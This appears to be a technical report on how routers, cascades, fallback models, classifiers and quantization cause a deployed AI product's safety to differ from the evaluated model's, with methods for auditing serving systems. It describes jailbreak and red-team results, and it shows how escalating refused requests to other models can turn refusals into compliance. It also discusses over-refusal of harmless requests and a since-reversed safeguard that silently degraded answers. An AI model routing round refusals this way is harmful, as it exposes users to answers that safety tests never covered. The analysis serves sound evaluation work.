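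Other cascades run several small models and call a larger one when they disagree. When the small models agree, the cascade returns their answer, whether it is a refusal or a harmful response. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (2024) defines a "safe deferral rule" for this kind of system, but "safe" there means that the cascade rarely keeps an incorrect answer, and the definition doesn't cover harm.

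Trained scorers are harder to predict. One trained on votes like those in Pasch's study would probably rate refusals poorly, so the cascade would send those requests to the next model. But in *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested six reward models (scorers used to train chat models) and found that they often favoured plain or explained refusals. The models undervalued partial answers that give general information without usable detail, which the 480 people in the study preferred to refusals. A cascade could therefore either return a refusal or send the request to the next model, depending on which scorer the operator chose.

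Commercial pressure may favour escalation. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared conversations in which a model refused a request with others in which it answered a nearly identical one. In 7 of the 13 cases with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal reduced the probability that users continued the conversation by 3 to 17 percentage points. An operator who adjusts a deferral rule to keep users engaged may therefore end up sending refused requests to another model without intending to weaken safety. Refusals also vary between samples, so even retrying the same model can turn a refusal into compliance.

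Some services already escalate certain refused requests to another model. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* describes a feature that tries the next model on a customer's list if the first is unavailable or declines on content moderation grounds. One example in the documentation lists a Claude model first and MythoMax, a 13-billion-parameter open model, second. The feature responds to errors, so it would escalate a request that a moderation filter blocked, but probably not one that the model refused in an ordinary written reply. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes a similar option for Claude models, in which the user gets a refusal only if every model on the list declines.

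No published study seems to have measured how much escalating refusals raises a service's harm rate. The figures in the table are calculations, and the real effect depends on how often different models fail on the same requests. Researchers could estimate this effect from existing data, since Zhang, Huang and colleagues recorded how each of their 12 models answered the same 5,500 harmful requests.

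### What evaluations of the components can bound

Evaluations of the separate models can still put an upper bound on the whole system's harm rate, if they cover every model in the pool. A pure router picks one model per request and changes neither the prompt nor the settings, so the chance of a harmful answer to a given request is the average of the models' chances, weighted by how often the router picks each one. That average can't be higher than the worst model's chance on the same request. If every model complies with a given request at most 1% of the time, so does the system, whichever models the router picks.

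This limit also holds for rare harms. If every model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of giving a certain dangerous answer, the router cannot raise the chance above that. The limit also doesn't depend on what share of requests each model receives, which is useful because a request's wording can influence which model a router picks.

The limit is weaker when testers know only each model's average over a test set. The system's average failure rate can then be as high as the sum of the models' averages, so two models that each fail on 10% of prompts could form a system that fails on 20%, as in the earlier example. If twelve models each pass a test with a 2% harm rate, testers can conclude only that the system's rate is at most 24%. To reach that rate, a router would have to pick the wrong model almost every time, which is unlikely to happen by accident. But a router that learned to prefer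 whichever model users like best might often pick the one that complies.

Testers can get a better limit by running every model on the same prompts, keeping the individual results, and counting the prompts on which at least one model failed. If no model failed on any prompt, a pure router passes the same test. If the service samples its answers, testers need enough answers per prompt to estimate each model's chance of failure.

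For a cascade, even on a single request, the corresponding limit on the chance of a harmful answer is the sum of the models' individual chances, because the user can receive a harmful answer only if at least one model wrote one. If two models each comply with a harmful request at most 5% of the time, the cascade complies at most 10% of the time, whatever the deferral rule. This limit assumes that each model sees only the original request. If the second model also reads the first one's answer, its harm rate may differ from the one measured in its evaluation.

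A limit on a system's harm rate does not limit how often the system refuses harmless requests, so testers have to measure those refusals separately. An operator could lower the harm rate by filling the pool with very cautious models, but users would notice more refusals of harmless requests. In Bhatti and Vaddina's data on 44 models, the model with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

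### Conversations that change models

These limits apply to single requests. In an ordinary evaluation of a conversation, the model reads earlier answers that it wrote itself. If a router chooses again at each turn, a model may have to continue a conversation that another model began, which no evaluation of the separate models covers.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured the effect of such switches on ordinary tasks. They tested every ordered pair of nine models, with the first model writing the early answers and the second writing only the last, and compared each result with that of the second model writing the whole conversation. On a test of following instructions that accumulate over three turns, the switch changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. The effect was statistically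 significant for 18 of the 72 pairs of different models, where chance alone would produce about four.

The order of the models mattered. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the early answers, GPT-5 nano's success rate rose by 13 points. In the opposite order, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell by 3.5 points, which could be chance. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the last model tends to follow the first one's format and habits, and note that scores for single models did not predict these effects. They measured answer quality, not refusals.

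The same tendency could make a system more or less safe. A strict model may keep helping with a harmful project if a permissive model answered the first questions, and a permissive model may keep refusing if a strict one refused earlier. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) provides indirect evidence for the first possibility. In long simulated conversations, models gave fewer safe answers over time, even though the simulated user's messages became safer. The study's explanation is that a model's own harmful answers make it more likely to keep helping. If so, harmful answers from another model might have a similar effect.

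The second model may also lack information that the first one had. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) studied handovers between models in the middle of a task, and its experiments gave the receiving model the visible conversation but not the first model's hidden reasoning. If a service does the same, the second model can't see any concerns about the user's intentions that appeared only in that reasoning.

Direct evidence on safety is missing. Bhatti and Vaddina searched for studies that switched models partway through a task during an attack and found none. Testing every switch would be a large job, because nine models form 72 ordered pairs even if each conversation changes models only once. An operator can avoid the problem by keeping each conversation with the model that started it. The limit for a pure router then applies to whole conversations, if each model's evaluation also used whole conversations.

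## What published safety reports measure in deployed products

When a company releases a language model, it usually publishes a safety report called a system card. Some figures in these cards describe a model running alone, while others describe the product that people use, including its filters, standing instructions and substitute models. Cards from OpenAI and Anthropic show that the two kinds of figures can differ widely.

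### GPT-5: one product, results for each model

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a single product with a router, but the GPT-5 system card reports safety results for each model separately. It focuses on the fast model, gpt-5-main, and the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and covers the smaller versions mostly in an appendix.

The two main models differed considerably. In one test, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into disallowed requests and counted the answers that broke its policies.

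| Type of request | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 3.3% |

Users of the product got a mixture of these rates that depended on the router. If the router sent 10% of the requests about non-violent crime to gpt-5-main, without regard to which prompts each model failed on, about 1.1% of the answers would break the policy. If it sent 90%, the figure would be 6.0%. The figure could reach 7.1%, the sum of the two rates, if the models failed on different prompts and the router sent each of those prompts to the model that failed on it.

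OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included how often users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. If those preferences resembled the votes against refusals that Pasch analysed, the router might gradually have sent more borderline requests to whichever model refused less, while the published figures for each model stayed correct.

OpenAI also offered gpt-5-thinking-pro, which runs gpt-5-thinking with additional computation in parallel. OpenAI did not repeat the safety tests for this setting because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies". That is reasonable if the extra computation doesn't change how often answers are unsafe, but choosing among several attempts can change this a lot. For example, if each of eight independent attempts has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the final answer would be unsafe 7.7% of the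 time if the selector picked an unsafe attempt whenever possible, and almost never if it picked a safe one whenever possible.

Routing continued with GPT-5.1 Auto in November 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) again reports results for each model, but adds early measurements from live use, which sometimes differed from the results of the prepared tests. On emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot), GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor in the tests but better in live use. The test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad answers from older models, so a model can handle them worse and still cause fewer problems in ordinary conversations.

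The model behind a product name can also change between cards. OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with two versions of GPT-5 Instant, dated August 15 and October 3. GPT-5.1 Instant beat the August version on every test of disallowed content, but did slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance.

### What "model-level" rates leave out

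OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) bases some of its estimates on real conversations. OpenAI took conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final answer to each. Software then labelled the new answers, and OpenAI used the labels to estimate that 0.0466% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs, or about one in 2,100, would break its harassment policy.

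OpenAI calls these "model-level" outputs because the estimates exclude the other layers of its safety system. It expects the true rates in production to be lower. This follows if the other layers only block answers, since blocking an answer can't create a new violation. If a layer passes the request to a second model, the user receives an answer that the estimate didn't cover, and the rate could in principle rise.

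Only the final answer in each test conversation came from GPT-5.4 Thinking, and Khraishi and colleagues found that switching models before the last turn can itself change results. OpenAI also notes that traffic changes over time and that it is hard to recreate everything a model sees in production. It therefore uses the estimates mainly to look for large increases in bad behaviour. They are better suited to this than to predicting an exact rate.

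### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model, two products

In June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one set of model weights as two products. Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and frontier AI development. They also screen for distillation, meaning attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers.

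The apps and the API handle flagged requests differently. At launch, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered these requests instead in the web, desktop and mobile apps, and the app notified the user. The API, which developers use to build their own products, blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Developers can then choose to have another model answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both the API and claude.ai, the web app, and identifies which one each test used, so readers can see how the serving system changes the results. The table gives results from a general test with harmful and harmless requests in seven languages. The API tests used no system prompt, while the claude.ai tests used a nearly final version of the app's system prompt.

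| Product | Harmful answers, API | Harmful answers, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, without safeguards | 2.91% | – | 0.03% | – |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 1.49% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 1.21% | 0.35% | 0.49% |

On this test, Fable 5's classifiers made no measurable difference, probably because they cover only a few subjects, while the test covers 16 policy areas. Fable 5's rate of harmful answers through the API was 0.15 percentage points above that of Mythos 5, which is within the margin of error. The app's instructions had a much larger effect, halving the rate of harmful answers and raising refusals of harmless requests from 0.01% to 0.49%. Anthropic also updated these instructions to correct most of a decline in how the model handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. A developer who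 builds a service on the API without similar instructions doesn't get that correction.

The classifiers matter much more in cybersecurity. Anthropic's launch post reports that Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tests when flagged requests were blocked. According to the system card, the product performs about as well as Opus 4.8 when it falls back instead of blocking. Both results are for Fable 5, but under different settings of the service.

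Anthropic also built an AI agent that tries for up to 400 turns to get a model to complete short hacking tasks. The agent succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. The agent could rewind the conversation after a block, so the 5% was probably measured with flagged requests blocked. In an app, flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 instead, so the 57% may be a better guide to how often such an attacker would succeed.

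paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post about the successor Fable 5.1, reports a similar pattern. In Anthropic's own attack tests on that version, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. This doesn't defeat the purpose of the fallback, which is to withhold abilities that attackers couldn't get elsewhere, and Opus 4.8 was already public. But it does mean that the safety of a flagged request depends on the evaluation of Opus 4.8.

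### How often the fallback model answers

Anthropic estimated that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback to another model, and described performance in the remaining sessions as effectively the same as that of Mythos 5. The 5% figure is a poor guide to which model answers harmful requests. When Anthropic ran about 440 automated investigations that tried to get Fable 5 to help with misuse, with its safeguards on, requests fell back to Opus in over half of the transcripts.

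In these investigations, Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8. Anthropic's main alignment assessment was larger, with about 2,900 investigations, but it tested Mythos 5 without Fable 5's classifiers and fallback. It is therefore stronger evidence about how the model behaves in sessions that never fall back.

Ordinary programming work can trigger the classifiers too. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that a model carries out through a command line, a classifier stopped Fable 5 in 20.9% of trials and Opus 4.8 took over. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. An average of the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 scores, weighted 79.1% to 20.9%, would predict 86.9% for Fable 5, which is 2.6 points above its actual score. Chance could explain the gap, because the benchmark has only 89 tasks. The flagged tasks may also be harder than average, or Opus 4.8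 may do worse when it takes over partway through.

When the classifiers rarely act, results for the bare model carry over well to the deployed product. On SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. Counting fallbacks can show whether a particular test measured only the underlying model. When Andon Labs, an outside tester, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business, no request fell back, so the results describe only that model.

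Anthropic says it set the classifiers to flag too much rather than too little so that it could release the model quickly. It uses Opus 4.8 as the fallback because it considers an answer from that model far better for the user than a refusal. It acknowledges that false alarms will frustrate people. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review, defends the trade-off by arguing that Anthropic would not have released Mythos 5 to everyone, so without the fallback users would have had Opus for all their requests instead of about 5% of them.

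### The safeguard that users could not see

One of Fable 5's safeguards originally made the model less effective when someone asked for help developing frontier language models, without switching models or telling the user. Anthropic was concerned that the model would help other companies build powerful AI without adequate safety measures. According to the first version of the card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Their methods included rewriting the prompt and adding steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that change a model's internal state to influence its behaviour.

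thezvi calls this a serious mistake, and reports that Anthropic reversed it within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction. Anthropic recorded the change in the card on June 11, two days after launch. Since then, flagged requests of this kind have fallen back to an Opus model like the others.

Tests of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 could not predict the answers produced under the hidden version of the safeguard, because those answers followed neither model's distribution. An outside tester who received a poor answer also could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguard had suppressed it. With a visible fallback, the tester can at least set the fallback answers aside and look up the evaluation of the model that wrote them.

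A test on average traffic would probably have missed the safeguard. Digital Applied (2026) puts the share of traffic it affected at about 0.03%, so a random sample of 1,000 requests would have only a 26% chance of including at least one affected request. But a researcher building training software for large models might have encountered it repeatedly.

### Changes after the report

Anthropic describes the card's harmful-request results for Fable 5 as a "point-in-time snapshot" from early June 2026. It then suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and restored it on July 1 with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls on the models.

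According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic loosened a different safeguard in August, reducing Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to cut false alarms while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Many biology questions that Opus 4.8 would have answered in June therefore went to Fable 5 from August. The relevant evaluation for those questions became Fable 5's instead of Opus 4.8's, although the product's name and weights did not change.

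Such changes can confuse users. According to paddo, when Fable 5 returned in July, many people were convinced it had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking group took a day to show that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

The current version, Fable 5.2, also uses fallbacks. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude apps send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Assessing Fable 5.2 as app users encounter it would therefore require safety results for at least three models. API customers have to configure fallbacks themselves. When Fable 5 launched, the rule was to fall back to the most recent Opus model, but Anthropic now also offers Opus 5.5, which neither of these app fallbacks uses.

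The page gives scores with safeguards on unless it notes otherwise, so many of them are results for the product. For cybersecurity, however, it lists Mythos 5.2, which scored 76.3% on one benchmark. That figure measures the model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so it would overstate what an ordinary user of Fable 5.2 can get.

### When the service itself goes wrong

The changes to Fable 5 were deliberate, but in August and early September 2025, Claude's answers became worse because of faults that Anthropic had not noticed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that users complained of poor or inconsistent responses, which at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic eventually traced them to three separate faults in its serving infrastructure.

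One fault sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the other two faults put odd characters or broken code in some outputs and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems. Its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had deployed fixes for all three by September 12 and closed the incident on September 17.

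Rerunning a safety evaluation on a healthy server would not have revealed these faults. Anthropic served Claude on three hardware platforms, so even a test of the live service could have missed a fault if its requests went to an unaffected platform. The misrouting alone could have changed any rate by at most 16 percentage points in the worst hour, and by less over a longer period in which a smaller share of requests was misrouted. The complaints were about quality, but a fault that selects unlikely tokens too often can also weaken refusals. The vLLM fault that ignored low temperature settings could have had this effect.

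Updates that work as intended can also cause problems. In spring 2025, OpenAI deployed a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew that version and changed the system prompt of the one that remained. For GPT-5, OpenAI measured sycophancy in prepared tests and in live use. In the tests, gpt-5-main's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In live use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. In this case, the test of the model predicted the change in the service quite well.

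### Who refused: the model or the API

An outside tester who sends requests to a company's API measures the whole system behind it. *RefusalBench*, for example, tested 19 models in May 2026 on identical biology prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. It estimates that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's API as elsewhere. This estimate is rough, with a range of 6 to 78 after allowing for similarities between answers from the same model.

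Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals (99.8%) carried the same code, which listed safety policy as the reason. The study therefore attributes the effect to the route by which users reach the models rather than to the models' weights. The refusal rates are not a measure of how Anthropic trained its models.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduces a Safety Index that distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model. The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common attack techniques. Models earn credit for refusing harmful requests and, with less weight, for answering harmless ones. For now, the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or child abuse.

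Suppose two services each refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests. In the first, the model refuses all 95 itself. In the second, a classifier blocks 90, and the model refuses five of the ten that get through. If an attacker finds wording that the classifier misses, the first service would probably still refuse most requests, while the second might comply with about half.

For the index, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own APIs, but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers without safety classifiers. This method suits the index's aim of simulating a motivated attacker, who can run an open model without any filter but can only reach a proprietary one through its developer. It is less useful to a customer choosing between hosted services, because the company hosting an open model may add classifiers.

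Even for a proprietary model, API test results may not apply to the app that most of the public uses. Fable 5's app passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8, but its API blocked them by default. The app also included instructions that halved the rate of harmful answers in Anthropic's tests, and the API omitted these by default.

### What outside testers receive before launch

Companies often give outside testers something other than the finished product. In its launch post, Anthropic reports that over 1,000 hours of effort in an external competition produced no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks most or all hacking tasks. According to the system card, participants in the public competition made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours, but they were attacking Opus 4.8 with safeguards that Anthropic acknowledges were similar but not identical to Fable 5's. A private competition on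 Fable 5 itself received only 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the final launch version of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a complete one. This shows that the competition's results made the safeguards look stronger against single questions than they were. It doesn't prove that Opus 4.8 was a poor substitute, because UK AISI's testers may have been more skilled than the competition's participants.

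For other risks, testers may need a version that the public will never use. Anthropic gave its biology experts an earlier, "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, without the training that makes the model refuse. Tests of this version show what the model could do if someone overcame its refusals, which is the right thing to measure for a dangerous ability, but they don't estimate how often the public product would help. Anthropic expected the final model to have similar relevant abilities but did not directly compare the two.

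European rules also refer to models. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories not to undermine "external model evaluations" by storing or analysing the test data without the testers' permission. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) discusses this commitment alongside Anthropic's practice, which included giving UK AISI an early snapshot of a model. The commitment protects the independence of such tests, but it does not itself require anyone to test the router, classifiers and fallback models that the company adds before release.

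## How to test a serving system against the evaluated model

Operators often check a change to their serving software by comparing accuracy benchmark scores before and after. Equal scores suggest that accuracy hasn't changed, but they are weak evidence that the system still has the target model's output distribution, and even weaker evidence that it still refuses the same requests.

### Why equal accuracy is not enough

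In *SpecPilot*, Li, Chai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite serving software to make speculative decoding faster. An agent rewarded for speed might take a shortcut that changes the output, so the researchers needed a check to catch this. To compare possible checks, they planted a fault that added 2 to the score of every seventh token in the vocabulary once an answer passed 2,048 tokens. This multiplied each altered token's odds against an unaltered token by about 7.4.

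With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the fault lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3.6 to +0.3). Correct software scored 0.3 points lower than the original (interval −1.6 to +0.7). Both intervals include zero, so the accuracy test could not identify the faulty system. A test that stopped at 2,048 tokens would have missed the fault regardless of the metric used.

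Safety can also fall when text quality barely drops or even improves. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, studied quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights in fewer bits. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, based on six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. It measured quality with BERTScore, which scores how closely an answer's meaning matches a reference answer. In nine combinations, quality fell by less than 2 points or improved, while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The table shows five of the nine.

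| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ, 4-bit | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Q2_K, about 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine were among the 11 combinations that used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit formats. Milder compression did much less harm. The study's automatic judge found that refusals changed by at most 2.7 points in the three formats that kept the most bits. A second judge relabelled 11,470 answers and confirmed all nine cases.

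Kadadekar compared 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure. In every pairing, the two rose together for some models and moved in opposite directions for others, so no quality measure would have worked as a warning of reduced safety across all the models. An operator who serves a compressed copy of the evaluated model, or adds one to a router's pool, therefore needs to test the copy's refusals directly.

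### Token forcing

Li and colleagues' own check, token forcing, compares the system with the target model one token at a time.

1. The serving system answers a set of prompts under greedy decoding.
2. The tester gives the target model each prompt together with the system's complete answer. One pass produces the target's next-token distribution at every position, given the text that the system actually wrote.
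3. The tester counts the mismatches, which are tokens that differ from the target's top choice.
4. For each mismatch, the tester computes the margin, ln p(top choice) − ln p(system's token).
5. The tester compares the number and size of the mismatches with those of a trusted system.

Because the target reads the system's text instead of writing its own, a single rounding error usually counts as a single mismatch.

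Some mismatches are normal. The original software mismatched on 0.72% of tokens, almost always where two tokens were nearly tied and rounding could reverse their order. To define a near-tie, Li and colleagues found the places where that software's answers first differed from what the target wrote when generating alone. The margin there never exceeded 0.232, which they rounded up to 0.25, the next multiple of 1/8. They call a margin large if it is above 0.5, twice this threshold. At a margin of 0.5, the target's top choice is 1.65 times as likely as the token the system wrote.

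A system fails under the rate rule if its mismatch rate exceeds the original software's by more than 0.5 percentage points, at 95% confidence. It also fails, under the event rule, if it produces large-margin mismatches significantly more often than the original software does, not counting those that an audit shows the original software can reproduce.

Token forcing easily detected the planted fault. The faulty system mismatched on 2.0% of tokens, compared with 0.73% for the correct one. For a smaller Qwen model, the rates were 2.4% and 0.52%. The auditors examined 200 large-margin mismatches from each faulty system and could explain only eight in one set and nine in the other.

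The method should also catch a program that draws its bonus tokens from the drafter. If one output token in eight is a bonus token and the drafter's top choice is wrong 20% of the time, this fault adds about 2.5 percentage points to the mismatch rate, well above the rate rule's limit.

A fault that affects only refusals is harder to detect from the overall rate. Suppose a system changes the first token of a refusal from "I" to "Sure" and then follows the target for the remaining 499 tokens. The mismatch rate rises by only 0.2 points, even if every test prompt is harmful, so the system passes the rate rule. The event rule would probably catch the change, because the margin between "I" (0.90) and "Sure" (0.08) in the three-token example is 2.4. But Li and colleagues used mathematics, programming and general chat prompts, which rarely call for a refusal, so a safety tester should also run token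 forcing on harmful prompts and examine the first few tokens separately.

### Checking sampled output

Token forcing works only for greedy output. At temperature 1, the target in the three-token example samples a token other than its top choice 10% of the time, so a mismatch no longer suggests an error.

If the server exposes its random seed, the tester can recompute each token with the method from *DiFR*. When the service is correct, over 98% of tokens match. The method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens, but detecting smaller changes, such as storing intermediate results in 8 bits, required about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The experiments did not include speculative decoding.

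Without the seed, a tester who has the target's weights can measure how surprising the output is. The surprisal of a token is −ln p(token), and its expected value under the target is the entropy H. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, score a whole answer as

z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²),

where sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t, Hₜ is the entropy there, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprisal. If the answer really came from the target, z is usually within a few units of zero. An answer from another model tends to contain tokens that the target finds unlikely, which raises z.

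In the three-token example, the average surprisal of the first token is 0.38 when the target writes it. A lossy rule that raises "Sure" from 8% to 39% increases this average to about 1.28. Over 100 answers, chance would typically move the average by 0.08, so the change would be obvious. Random variation in the other tokens would hide the change if we scored a 500-token answer as a whole, which is another reason to examine the openings separately.

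An operator should compute these scores at the temperature the user requested. API-TAIL instead fits a temperature to the answers, to avoid flagging an honest provider that uses different settings. For an operator, fitting the temperature could hide a server that ignores the requested one, as an earlier version of vLLM did when it checked drafts.

A tester who can see only a service's text output can use a two-sample test, which compares many answers from the service with many from a trusted copy of the model. The test in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) lines up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where their tokens match. If the two systems have the same distribution, answers from different systems match as often, on average, as answers from the same system. With 25 prompts and about 10 answers per prompt from each system, the test had a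 median 77.4% chance of telling a compressed or watermarked model from the original, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models, for less than $1 each.

The same method can test whether the two systems refuse equally often by comparing safety labels instead of tokens. This measures the behavior that matters for safety, but it usually needs far more answers. Comparing tokens detects small changes with few answers, though many of those changes have nothing to do with safety.

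### Identifying the model behind a service

Several newer tests help customers check whether a provider is secretly substituting a cheaper model. They matter for safety because a router also sends some requests to a different model. Substitution is harder to detect when it is partial and most answers still come from the right model.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly asks a service to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) asks for random digits and strings, and uses a small pilot study to decide how many requests the audit needs. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the limit of a model's knowledge.

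| Test | Requests | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 | Answers from a trusted copy | 77% median power when the whole service is compressed or watermarked |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | Access to a trusted service | High detection rates when another model answers every request |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 | The model's weights | 33% to 100% power when the main substitute tested answers 10% of requests |
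| Zhang and colleagues | Set by the pilot | Access to trusted services for the model and likely substitutes | 85% average power when another model answers 30%, for pairs that are different enough |
| *KBF* | Two rounds | Reference answers from the model | 95% power once a model of similar class answers 22% to 55% |

These audits are cheap. Miao and colleagues estimate that each costs $0.003 to $0.048, and Mei and colleagues paid less than $0.16 for the requests and used a GPU for two to eight minutes. But substitution is hard to detect when it affects only a small share of answers. When Mei and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' test to allow for legitimate differences in settings, it never detected 10% substitution on short answers with 200 requests. On long answers, their own test almost always missed one deployment of the previous Qwen release, even when that deployment produced a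 quarter of the answers.

A more basic problem is that a router chooses a model based on the request. It could send requests for a random digit to the evaluated model and harmful requests to a weaker one, and the service would still pass an audit based on random digits. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could also recognise the audit's prompts and treat them differently. The tests by Gao and colleagues and by Mei and colleagues are more useful here because they can run on ordinary text, including the harmful prompts from a safety evaluation.

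An identity test is also a poor substitute for a safety test. Mei and colleagues count some 4-bit versions of a model as honest service, and on short answers their test flagged services that used 4-bit weights in at most 1.3% of audits. In Kadadekar's study, two common 4-bit formats removed many of the refusals from some small models. A service can therefore pass an identity test after its refusals have changed, although the two studies used different models and formats, so they don't show that the audited services were unsafe. A flag may also reflect only differences in compression or kernels, since Zhang and colleagues flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that were serving the same model.

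### How many answers a test needs

Suppose testers give 100 harmful prompts to both systems under greedy decoding, and no safety label changes. If the true rate of change were 3%, they would still see no changes about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.048. So at 95% confidence, the result rules out only rates above about 3%. More generally, n prompts with no changes rule out rates above about 3/n.

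Ruling out a harm rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a harmful answer, and ruling out one above one in a million takes about 3 million. If one answer is harmful, the 30,000 rises to about 47,000. The 30,000 trials could be 300 prompts with 100 sampled answers each, but the limit would then apply to the average rate on those 300 prompts, not to harmful requests in general.

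Grader errors also matter at this scale. A grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would produce about 30 false alarms in 30,000 trials, so a person has to check every flag. In Kadadekar's study of batching, only 17 of 63 apparent changes were real. Missed harms are worse because nobody reviews the answers the grader doesn't flag. If the grader misses half of all harmful answers, 30,000 trials with no detected harm rule out only harm rates above two in 10,000.

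Comparing two systems takes more data than limiting the rate of one. To detect a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂, each system needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

answers. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 to 80% power. Detecting a doubling from 0.047%, OpenAI's estimate for harassment by GPT-5.4 Thinking, takes about 50,000 answers per system, which would contain about 24 violations from one system and 47 from the other. A tenfold increase would show up with only about 2,300 per system.

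Showing that two rates are close requires an equivalence test. If both systems truly refuse 98% of harmful requests, testers need about 3,400 independent answers from each to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates are within one percentage point.

Two designs need far fewer answers. If a service uses greedy decoding and its answers to 300 prompts all get the same labels as the evaluated model's, the rate of changed labels is at most about 1%, and the refusal rate can shift by no more than that. For a router, testers can record which model answered each of 300 harmful requests. If the evaluated model answered all of them, with the same prompt and settings as in its evaluation, the system's harm rate is within about one percentage point of that model's.

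### Matching the test to the mechanism

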